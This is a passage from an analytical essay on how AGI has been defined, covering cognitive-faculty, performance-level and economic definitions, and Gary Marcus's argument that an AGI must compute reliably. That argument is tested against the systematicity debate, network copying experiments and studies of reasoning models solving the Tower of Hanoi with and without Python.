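The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Exact calculation is not one of the ten faculties, though many tasks in reasoning and problem solving could depend on it. The researchers want to measure what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so a system that follows explicit rules and one that has learned an approximation would get the same credit for the same answers.

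Burnell and colleagues pay more attention to inconsistency than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They note that a model given the same task several times can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps. But they treat this variation as noise that makes a score uncertain, and propose estimating that uncertainty and reporting it with the score. Suppose one system always solves the same 80% of problems, while another has an 80% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Their average scores would be the same, with more uncertainty around a single measurement of the second. The difference matters much more to someone who wants to rely on the answers, because the first system's failures are predictable.

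According to Kahn, the DeepMind researchers suggest that an AGI would have to reach at least the human median in all ten faculties. They describe a system with this profile more cautiously, as likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. They add that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though even this would need further scrutiny.

Requiring a system to reach the median in every faculty is stricter than requiring it to be like the average person. Half the people in the sample are above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one person in 1,024. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one faculty.

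Nobody can yet apply the scheme in full, because good private tests don't exist for many of the faculties. The profiles in the paper are therefore of hypothetical systems. In Google's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) name half of the taxonomy's faculties as the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offer $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties.

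### Levels of performance and breadth

DeepMind's taxonomy builds on *Levels of AGI* (2023), which treats AGI as a matter of degree. In that paper, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rate a system on two scales, how well it performs and how general it is. The performance scale has six levels.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
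| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

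A general system's level depends on its performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and placed no system at the higher general levels. They thought level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

The two scales make many arguments easier to follow. One person may say that AGI has arrived because a chatbot can attempt almost any task, while another may deny it because the chatbot does most tasks worse than a professional. With the scales, they can agree about the facts and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

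"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. This standard is harder to meet than one based on the general population, particularly for rare skills. The median adult can't translate Finnish, so a very poor translator would outperform most of the population but fall far below the median of people who know Finnish.

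A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so by the percentiles alone it would be a narrow system at level 5. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI. Under their scheme, then, exact calculation by ordinary software doesn't count as intelligence. An AGI doesn't have to be good at exact calculation either, since a system can fail some tasks and keep its level as long as it does well enough on most.

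The definition did not settle which tasks belong on the list or how many of them make up "most". Without a list, two people could apply the same percentiles to the same system and assign it different levels.

### Work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test rather than a psychological one, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In one respect this is more demanding than the definition based on a well-educated adult, because the system has to do better than people, and it competes with surgeons, lawyers and engineers at their own jobs. Having no long-term memory would count against a system only to the extent that it made the system worse at paid work.

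Several of the words are open to dispute. "Most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the money that employers pay for them. The charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, but people who apply it to chatbots often seem to. The economy also changes as machines improve. Before electronic computers, employers paid large numbers of people to do calculations by hand. Machines now do almost all of that work, so it is a small part of what people are paid to do today. A definition tied to the current economy can therefore become harder to meet each time a machine takes over another job. Tying it to the economy of 2018 would avoid this, but the definition would eventually be out of date.

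Hendrycks and colleagues separate their definition from economic ones for a similar reason. They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could match the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult and still not be a Replacement AI, because it has no robot body, costs too much to run or lacks specialized training.

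The meaning of AGI became a commercial question for OpenAI in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Kahn writes that the agreement made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models, but only those that fell short of AGI. Reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable models by declaring that they were AGI.

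In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. According to a 2024 report by the technology publication The Information, which Kahn cites, the new contract defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Lawyers may have liked this definition because a profit figure is easier to check than whether a system reasons like an adult, which the parties might dispute for years.

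The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence, though. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone, a narrow technology, generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. A fully general AI might also earn little if several companies had one and competition drove the price down to the cost of electricity. Profit also depends on how a company runs its business. Kahn reports that OpenAI had revenues of $13 billion in 2025 but used up $8 billion in cash, and that it didn't expect to break even until 2030. A company could get closer to the threshold by raising prices or cutting research, without changing what its models can do.

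In October 2025, the two companies announced revised terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less from such a declaration. The announcement didn't give the panel a definition of AGI to apply.

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman raised another economic test when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about an AI that could start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion. Kahn objects that this is narrower than most definitions of AGI, since building such a business might not require the full range of human abilities. An AI could also pass the test by luck. If a million AI agents each started a company, overexcited investors might briefly value one of the companies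 at $1 billion.

### Which people, on which tasks, with which tools?

Apart from the profit threshold and Fridman's test, all these definitions need a human standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" doesn't supply one, because people differ in culture, schooling, upbringing and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine scores. He adds that people aren't general in any formal sense. They do well in the surroundings that prepared them and fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

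He proposes that any claim about AGI should specify four things: the set of possible tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use, including time, memory, computing power and tools. He says a claim without these specifications is undefined rather than false.

Whether a machine's average score is above human level can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose the only tasks are writing letters and long multiplication. A machine scores 0.9 on letters and 0.4 on multiplication, while a person with pencil and paper scores 0.8 and 0.7. If nine tasks in ten are letters, the machine averages 0.85 and the person 0.79, so the machine is above human level. If half the tasks are letters, the same scores give the machine an average of 0.65 and the person 0.75, so the machine is below human level.

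Majumdar also defines a stricter measure than an average: the highest score that a system reaches or exceeds on some large share of tasks. If that share is 95%, letters alone aren't enough, even when they make up nine tasks in ten, so the machine's score falls to 0.4 and the person's to 0.7. Someone who needs every kind of task done acceptably would prefer the person, even though the machine's average output is better.

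He is right to demand specifics, but he goes too far in concluding that a comparison with people can't serve as a definition. Horsepower began as a comparison with horses, which also vary, so engineers agreed on a number. Burnell and colleagues similarly specify a sample of adults and test them under the same conditions as the machine, so anyone who objects to the sample knows what it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with a "well-educated adult", but their standard varies by test, from the average adult's speed to the 90th percentile on pattern puzzles and the top mark on a college-level exam. They estimate that a top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above among those who take it. Full marks in mathematics also require competition-level geometry and multivariable calculus. Few university graduates could pass everything,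 and the paper acknowledges this by saying that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas, not simply someone with a degree. A machine that scores below 100% may therefore still be at least as capable overall as a typical educated person.

Allowing tools can change how a machine compares with people, even when the people and tasks stay the same. Very few adults can multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, so a machine that got 70% of such products right without tools would outperform almost everyone in a sample of people who also had none. With calculators, most of the same people would get nearly every product right, and a machine that used its calculator correctly only 70% of the time would fall well below the median.

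## Why might AGI have to compute reliably?

In a June 2025 essay, Marcus takes the failure of leading models on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi as a sign that they are far from AGI. He also raises an objection to this argument. An anonymous user of the social network X had pointed out that many people fail at eight disks too. If those people are generally intelligent, the same failure can't show that a machine isn't.

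Marcus accepts that people don't always compute reliably, but he argues that AGI should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability" rather than aim to copy people.

### The argument in steps

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People make mistakes in long, tedious computations.
2. People invented calculators and computers to do those computations without mistakes.
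3. We want AGI for work such as scientific research and running infrastructure.
4. That work often depends on exact computation, and mistakes in it can be very costly.
5. A system shouldn't count as AGI unless it is fit for the work we want AGI to do.
6. So AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer.

The essay states the first three premises in nearly these words. Marcus relies on the fourth when he says he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic. He never states the fifth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because premises 1 to 4 show only that an AGI that made such mistakes would be disappointing.

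When the magazine *Communications of the ACM* reposted Marcus's essay, which envisions combining human and machine strengths, one reader replied, "We already have this", presumably meaning people who use computers. A scientist with a laptop does combine these strengths. If an adaptable but error-prone AI replaced her and used the same laptop, the computations would be just as reliable. So the premises support having reliable computation somewhere in the system, but not necessarily inside the neural network.

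The essay also contains three claims that need different kinds of support:

- Reliability is desirable. An AGI that computed reliably would be better than one that didn't.
- Reliability is part of what "AGI" means. A system without it isn't an AGI, however capable it is otherwise.
- Reliability needs symbolic machinery. A neural network won't compute reliably unless the system also applies explicit rules to symbols.

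Someone can want AI to be reliable without making reliability part of the definition of AGI, just as people want reliable cars but still call one that breaks down a car. Someone can also make reliability part of the definition without having a view on how engineers should achieve it.

The best reason Marcus gives for wanting reliability may be predictability, rather than infrastructure. His follow-up essay, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, notes that some large models solved the Tower of Hanoi with six disks but failed by eight. A user who tried six would have thought the model had mastered the puzzle. A program that applies the recursive procedure does the same thing at every size, so success with six disks is good evidence that it will succeed with eight. Without that assurance, he says, users have to test everything all the time.

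How much reliability matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for ten product names loses little if two are bad. Marcus himself expects language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least the next decade.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

The claim about symbolic machinery comes from an older dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two accounts of how people think. In the account they call Classical, thinking consists of operations on structured expressions made of symbols, much as in a conventional computer. Connectionists instead modelled the mind as a neural network, in which many simple units add up the signals they receive and pass on a result.

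Fodor and Pylyshyn based their main argument on systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands that sentence can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

A symbolic system can represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c stand for the three people. Because it builds the thought from these parts, it can also build I(b, c, a). Its inferences also depend on the form. To conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire, it replaces *a* with "someone", and the same replacement works for any other names.

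A network might represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity, with no separate part for Ann. Nothing in its design would then guarantee that if it can handle one sentence, it can handle the other. Training might produce both abilities, but the theory wouldn't explain why they always occur together in people.

Goodale and Mascarenhas emphasize that the dispute was about this explanation, not about whether a network could ever behave systematically. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could use the language perfectly by storing a list of all four, but the list wouldn't explain why no speaker has only some of them. They admit that a symbolic system could also be designed with gaps, for example by allowing only *a* to come first, but this would require an extra rule, which would itself need a reason.

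Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out symbolic operations, and thought the brain might be such a network. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their argument as a dilemma for connectionists. Either networks can't reproduce systematic thought, or they reproduce it by implementing a symbolic system, in which case the explanation of systematic thought is still symbolic.

This argument supports Marcus's conclusion less than it may seem to. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, people already have symbolic machinery, yet they still forget to carry when they add. So symbolic machinery isn't enough for reliable computation. A computer also has accurate memory and hardware that can repeat a step millions of times without error.

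### A network that couldn't copy odd numbers

Marcus's early work is closer to the problem of computation. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) asks what output should go with 7 if 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Most people would say 7. But the examples also fit the rule "leave even numbers alone and subtract 1 from odd ones", which gives 6. Since the examples fit both rules, the answer depends on which rules a learner tends to prefer.

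Marcus (2003) gives a fuller version in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001. A variable is a placeholder, such as *x*, that can stand for any item of some kind. An operation over variables applies to whatever the variable stands for. The simplest case is copying, f(x) = x. Copying is also a good test of whether a learner has the rule, because every new input needs a new output, so memorized answers don't help.

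Suppose that a learner sees these examples of copying in binary:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he then tested it on odd numbers, it generally answered 1110 for 1111, where people answer 1111.

The cause is the way the network learns. Each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit, with a layer of "hidden" units in between. The training method, called back-propagation, adjusts every connection a little after each example. For a connection that leaves an input unit, the adjustment is:

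change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the input unit

The last input unit's activity is 0 in every training example, so training never changes the weights on the connections from that unit. The weights into each output unit change according to that unit's own error. The correct value for the last output unit is always 0, so it learns to produce 0. The other three output units learn to copy, but this doesn't help the last one. In effect, the network has learned four separate tasks, and nothing in its training makes it treat the four digits alike.

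A second experiment ruled out the explanation that the last input unit was unused. Marcus added a switch that set the network either to copy a number or to invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, which gave it practice with a final 1, but to copy only the even ones, and it still couldn't copy 1111.

None of the network's training examples had a final 1, and the network extended that pattern. Marcus doesn't claim that this was a mathematical mistake. He also says that people don't always generalize freely. In an experiment by other researchers, people who learned to correct their aim with a computer mouse at one or two locations corrected it much less elsewhere.

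His argument is about what a particular kind of training produces in a particular kind of network. He doesn't claim that networks can't follow rules. For example, a network could have one input unit, whose level of activity represents a number, and a single connection to one output unit. If the weight of the connection is 1, the output equals the input for every number. This network can learn to copy from a few examples because it has only one weight to learn, but it couldn't learn a telephone directory, in which each name has an arbitrary number.

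### Do the old arguments apply to language models?

Today's language models are far larger than these networks and designed differently. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the new systems undermine the old case for symbols. Language models use a design called the transformer, in which information at one position in a text can direct the model to information at another. The paper compares this to how a conventional computer looks up an address in memory. This mechanism could help with copying, because the model can use it at many positions instead of learning each one separately.

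Griffiths and colleagues also cite the behaviour of language models. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Later models write programs fluently, and programming languages are symbolic systems. The researchers acknowledge that changes in capitalization or spelling can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

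They add that people don't follow rules perfectly either. People lose track of sentences with many nested clauses, and knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. A network that makes these mistakes may therefore be a better model of human thought than a purely symbolic system.

Evidence that neural networks can match people is a good reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to explain human thinking. It is a weaker reply to Marcus, who wants a machine that doesn't make the mistakes people make, because it doesn't show whether networks can compute more reliably than people without explicit symbols.

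Goodale and Mascarenhas provide some evidence that the old problem persists in a transformer. In 2023 Brenden Lake, one of the researchers behind *Whither symbols*, and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. Some words in each language stood for coloured discs, and others were instructions, such as "repeat the previous disc three times". Lake and Baroni hoped this practice would teach the network to combine familiar words in new ways, and reported that one version was "perfectly systematic".

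Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new strings from the language that Lake and Baroni used for evaluation, trying every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 strings right under every assignment, 25 wrong under every assignment, and the other 24 right under only some. In one example, accuracy fell from 62% to 16% when the colour missing from the practice strings was yellow instead of green.

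The instructions in the training data all produced two to eight discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times or just once, which is the same as copying it. The researchers also trained a new network on data that left out the instructions producing four discs. It couldn't reliably produce four, although it had been trained on three and five.

These results show that training a transformer on rule-governed examples doesn't guarantee that it will learn general rules. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because this network was small and trained on one narrow task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on the new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better than the network.

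The weak version of the claim that reliability needs symbols is true almost by definition. Marcus says that a network that copies any number correctly *implements* an algebraic rule, much as a computer chip does. If so, a network that learned to compute perfectly would count as a symbolic system, so it could not be a counterexample to this version.

The strong version is that ordinary training won't produce such a rule, so engineers have to supply the symbolic machinery themselves. Future networks could refute this prediction. Marcus seems to have something like it in mind in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, where he writes that symbol manipulation "must be part of the mix" and that combining it with neural networks is "likely a necessary condition" for progress. His evidence includes that models, unlike calculators, become less accurate at multiplication as the numbers get longer. This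 is a reason to expect errors from the models he discusses, but it doesn't show that better training couldn't remove the problem.

While playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept compact symbolic notes on such things as the length of each mechanism and the effect of each control. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds this "extraordinarily vindicating", but says the key question is how robust the ability is. The notes suggest that symbols are useful. But if a trained network learned to write and use them without separate symbolic machinery, they count against the strong version of his view. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

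### Are people generally intelligent?

The anonymous user's objection is also an argument against making reliability part of the meaning of AGI:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. People can't do long computations reliably without aids.
3. So a system can have general intelligence without doing long computations reliably.

The conclusion follows, and Marcus starts from the second premise. Hendrycks, Marcus and their colleagues support the first by describing human beings as the only existing example of general intelligence. Someone could still deny it by saying that human abilities are too specialized to be general, but then it is unclear what an AGI is supposed to resemble.

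In his follow-up essay, Marcus replies that we are entitled to expect more of machines than of ourselves. He points out that cars can keep going for longer than people and that calculators get their sums right, and he says AGI "should be a step forward". This is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that reliability is desirable, because we can expect a machine to have an ability without making that ability part of its definition.

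He also accuses his opponents of a bait and switch. He says they promise an AGI that will revolutionize the world, and when their systems fail, they ask for credit anyway because people make errors too. The complaint is fair against anyone who says both things, but it doesn't apply to someone who has only used "AGI" to mean a machine with roughly human abilities.

In the original essay, he also replies that people often fail for lack of memory, while language models have gigabytes of it. The comparison is a little misleading, because most of those gigabytes hold weights that stay fixed while the model works on a puzzle. To keep track of the disks, it mainly has the text in front of it. Still, the model can write down the position of every disk after each move, which a person working in her head can't do. So lack of memory does seem a weaker excuse for the model than for a person, especially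 one without pencil and paper.

### AGI or superintelligence?

If AGI has to do everything that people can do and also compute better than they can, the definition may describe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the research and consulting company Forrester, accuses Marcus of this. It says that he helped develop a human-level definition, then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester has its own definition to promote, under which Astra is already a "competent" AGI, but the accusation deserves an answer.

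One reason AGI might have to compute reliably is that reliable arithmetic is an odd sign of superintelligence, since a cheap calculator has it. Few people would call a machine superintelligent if it had the abilities of an ordinary office worker but never made a mistake in a sum. It would be better than the worker in one respect, but not much better than the worker with a spreadsheet.

Marcus sometimes asks for much more than correct arithmetic. When he explains why he likes AI, he describes combining the causal reasoning of "our best scientists" with the computing power of modern machines. Such a system would have the abilities of a few exceptional people, plus one that none of them has. If that is the minimum for AGI, Forrester has a point. Requiring a machine to carry digits correctly is a far more modest demand, and the two shouldn't share a definition.

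### What the word has meant, and what it should mean

A definition can describe how people use a word or prescribe how they ought to use it. Lawmakers who set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers choose a useful threshold, whatever people ordinarily mean by "drunk", and we judge the limit by its effects on road safety. A dictionary that gave the same limit as the ordinary meaning of "drunk" would be wrong.

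Marcus's June 2025 essay reads like a prescription, because he writes about what AGI "should" be, the vision he has always had, and the kind of AGI that doesn't interest him. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is closer to a description. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks. They count reliability among the core properties of general intelligence and accuse others of weakening the definition.

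The history of AGI definitions supports requiring robustness and flexibility. Gubrud, Goertzel and Wang all wanted systems that could cope with many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, and passing a fixed set of tests doesn't establish that. But none of their definitions requires a machine to do long calculations without error. In Legg and Hutter's formula, accuracy raises an agent's score only as far as it helps the agent achieve its goals. Gubrud expected machines to be able to calculate exactly, but he treated this as a reason they would probably surpass people once they matched them.

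"Reliability" can mean that a system still works when conditions change, or that it makes almost no mistakes in a long computation. A good nurse is reliable in the first sense but might be very bad at multiplying six-digit numbers in her head. The historical evidence favours including the first kind of reliability in the meaning of AGI, but the argument about the Tower of Hanoi depends on the second.

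Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as a recent reaffirmation of the original standard. But that definition fits poorly with Marcus's vision of combining human and machine strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are concerned with abilities that well-educated individuals frequently possess, not with a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know and can do. They call the result "human-level AI". They also allow for occasional slips in arithmetic in their scoring, which Marcus says an AGI shouldn't make.

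Marcus could defend both positions. People who sign a joint definition don't always get everything they want. The paper also says that an AGI can "match or exceed" an educated adult, so he could treat its definition as the minimum and his own vision as the goal. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the two, but it would make machine-like reliability a feature of the AGI that Marcus wants, not part of what "AGI" means, since a system that reaches the minimum would already be an AGI.

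In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, he himself distinguished what "AGI" means from whether it should be the goal. According to the trade publication R&D World, he said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". His favourite example of AI was AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. It is consistent to prefer a dependable specialist system to an AGI only if "AGI" doesn't just mean whatever AI we most want.

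Redefining AGI to require reliable computation is acceptable if people know the definition is new. The practical reason to do so is that a looser definition may lead people to trust systems too much. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that, as institutions come to depend on AI, overestimating it could lead people to misplace trust and responsibility. But a system that still made mistakes in long sums might put many people out of work or help someone carry out an attack. If governments waited for it to become reliable before treating it as AGI, they could act too late. The two dangers probably call for separate warnings rather than a stricter definition.

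### How reliable would it have to be?

No physical machine computes without limit, as Marcus himself noted in 1998. A program that can represent numbers only up to 2^64 can't copy 2^64 + 1, and he pointed out that such limits apply to computers, networks and people. A definition that required perfect reliability would therefore exclude every machine and person. A workable definition would have to specify a success rate, a set of tasks, a maximum size, and the time and memory available.

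Marcus doesn't give these figures, and no single success rate would suit every purpose. If a company uses a system to calculate 10,000 payslips a month and 99.9% of them are right, about ten employees receive the wrong pay each month. At 99.9999%, the company can expect one wrong payslip about every eight years. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent for a person doing mental arithmetic but unacceptable for payroll software.

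Marcus could instead set the threshold by how a system fails. A system that applies a rule should fail only when it runs out of memory or time, and more of either should let it handle larger cases without new training. A system that has learned an approximation may fail long before it reaches those limits. In his follow-up essay, Marcus concedes that the Tower of Hanoi solution for twelve disks may be too long for some models to write out, but says that the 255 moves for eight disks are well within their limits. This test would allow for the limits on memory and time that every machine has, though it would also need to allow for rare hardware faults. It would exclude every unaided human, which is a problem only if the test is meant to define general intelligence.

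### The best case on each side

Marcus's argument is more persuasive if he drops the claim about what "AGI" has always meant and addresses people who predict what AGI will do. Someone who says that AGI will run power grids or transform science has to mean a system that can do those things. If the work requires exact computation, the system has to compute exactly, even if the definition of "AGI" doesn't require it. Reliable computation has also been cheaply available for decades, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. A forecaster could avoid this conclusion by predicting something more modest, such as a system that does no more than an educated adult can and also makes mistakes.

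The best opposing argument starts from Marcus's own second premise. The people who invented calculators and computers couldn't compute reliably. They noticed that they made mistakes, developed written methods and ways of checking them, and eventually built machines to do the work. On this view, their general intelligence lay in finding and fixing this weakness, and error-free arithmetic was one of its products. An AI would therefore need to recognize when it can't trust its calculations and find a better way to do them. One that got long sums wrong and never noticed would fall short by this standard too.

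## Do calculators and code interpreters count as part of the system?

A language model that makes mistakes multiplying two long numbers can still give an exact answer by writing one line of Python for an interpreter to run. Whether today's systems already meet Marcus's demand for reliable computation therefore depends on whether the interpreter counts as part of the system.

People draw the boundary in at least three places:

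- Test the model alone, with every tool switched off.
- Test the whole system as people use it, including its tools, notes and search.
- Count a tool only if the system itself decides when to use it and checks the result.

If a company adds a filter that detects multiplications and sends them to a calculator before they reach the model, the product will multiply perfectly. But the model is no better at multiplication than before and plays no part in calling the calculator, so only someone who tests the whole product would count multiplication as one of the system's abilities.

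"Tools Are All You Need", an essay in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), defends a very strong version of the whole-system view. It argues that a language model already does what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast, intuitive thinking, and that outside tools can do the slow, deliberate kind, so the two together are enough for true artificial intelligence. It concedes that developers still have to teach the model to recognize which kind of problem it is facing.

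This view needs some limit on which tools count. Otherwise, engineers could give a product a separate program for every test on a list, and the product would pass them all without being able to do anything new. A general-purpose code interpreter is a better candidate for inclusion, because it contains no solution to a puzzle until someone writes one.

### Why Apple's researchers barred tools

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study that Marcus relies on, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles without a code interpreter. In an appendix, they explain to critics why they allowed no tools.

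They wanted to test whether the models could understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps. Programs that solve these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so in their view a correct answer from such a program would not show whether the models have those abilities. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand in a mathematics exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

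The comparison is a good reason to bar tools from some tests, but it fits long puzzles badly. A teacher wouldn't set an integral with a thousand routine steps, because she would learn little about a student's understanding from a slip at step 600. A student who wrote her own integration software would also show more understanding than one who did a single integral by hand. A model that writes a Tower of Hanoi program deserves less credit than that student, since it may have memorized the program.

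Whether tools should count also depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher may want to know what a student can do without a calculator, while an employer hiring an engineer wants to know what she can do with her usual software. Definitions of AGI that refer to economically valuable work are closer to the employer's question.

Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and so appears to understand the language. The researchers argue from this that a system could use tools effectively without understanding the problem, which is possible. But the person in the room follows explicit rules by hand, which is what they asked the models to do when they supplied an algorithm and told them to follow it. If the thought experiment works, neither using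 tools effectively nor executing an algorithm by hand proves understanding.

Their remaining argument is that reliable tool use requires the same systematic thinking as the puzzles. They doubt that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps can write complex code or coordinate several tools. If they are right, models that break down on long puzzles should also have trouble writing programs to solve them.

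### The same puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, tested this on Apple's four puzzles. They used two pairs of models, each made up of a standard model and its reasoning version: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with Qwen 3 Thinking. Every model tried every puzzle size five times under each of four conditions:

- It answered directly, without tools.
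- It wrote code-like instructions and then traced through them itself.
- It worked in up to five stages, using a scratchpad to carry notes from one stage to the next.
- It wrote a Python program, which an interpreter ran.

The table gives DeepSeek-R1's successes out of five. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks; in River Crossing, it ferries pairs of people under restrictions; and in Checker Jumping, it swaps two rows of checkers.

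| Puzzle | No tools | Traced its own code | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 a side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

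The prediction was wrong for the Tower of Hanoi. All four models failed every attempt at nine or more disks without Python and succeeded at every attempt with it. Even Qwen 3, which solved five disks only once in five tries without Python, solved thirteen disks every time with it. A model can evidently write a short recursive program to solve the puzzle without being able to carry out the 8,191 moves that thirteen disks require.

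The condition in which models traced their own code helps to explain why. In that condition they never succeeded at nine disks, so writing the solution as code wasn't enough, and they needed something else to run it. This suggests that they had the method but failed to execute it, though some of the failures may reflect limits on how much text a model could produce.

With Python, each model's score on a given puzzle was also the same at every size from 3 to 13, which is the kind of predictability Marcus wants. One would expect this if a program that solves a puzzle at one size solves it at every size.

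The models still performed differently when they had Python. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking succeeded five times out of five at every size, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded once and Qwen 3 twice. They all had the same interpreter, so the difference must come from the programs they wrote. This is evidence against the claim that testing models with tools reveals nothing about how well they understand a problem.

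The Checker Jumping results give some support to Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. With three checkers on each side, there are only 140 possible arrangements, and a program that tried every legal move would find the answer almost instantly. Yet no model succeeded, even with Python. Either the models couldn't turn the rules into a working program, or something was wrong with the prompt or the checking. If they couldn't write the program, they weren't simply reciting solutions from memory, as the researchers suggest they might. The researchers accept that tools are valuable when a model has to work out an unknown program for itself.

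The study has several weaknesses. Five attempts is a small sample, and the researchers told the models to write Python, so the results don't show whether the models would have chosen to use it. The River Crossing scores for large groups are doubtful. With a boat for three, as in Apple's original setting, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved it four times out of five with as many as 13. The abstract also overstates the results in saying that reasoning models consistently outperform standard ones when both have tools. They tied on the Tower of Hanoi with Python, and Qwen 3 beat its reasoning version on some Blocks World puzzles with the scratchpad.

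### Unreliable use of a reliable tool

Marcus accepts that outside code helps, but objects that models don't write it reliably. This matters even when the tool is perfect. Suppose a model calls a calculator for 95% of the multiplications that need one, and copies the numbers correctly in 99% of those calls. For the other 5%, it predicts the digits itself and gets 30% right. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.30, or a little under 96%. Most of the errors come from multiplications it never sent to the calculator.

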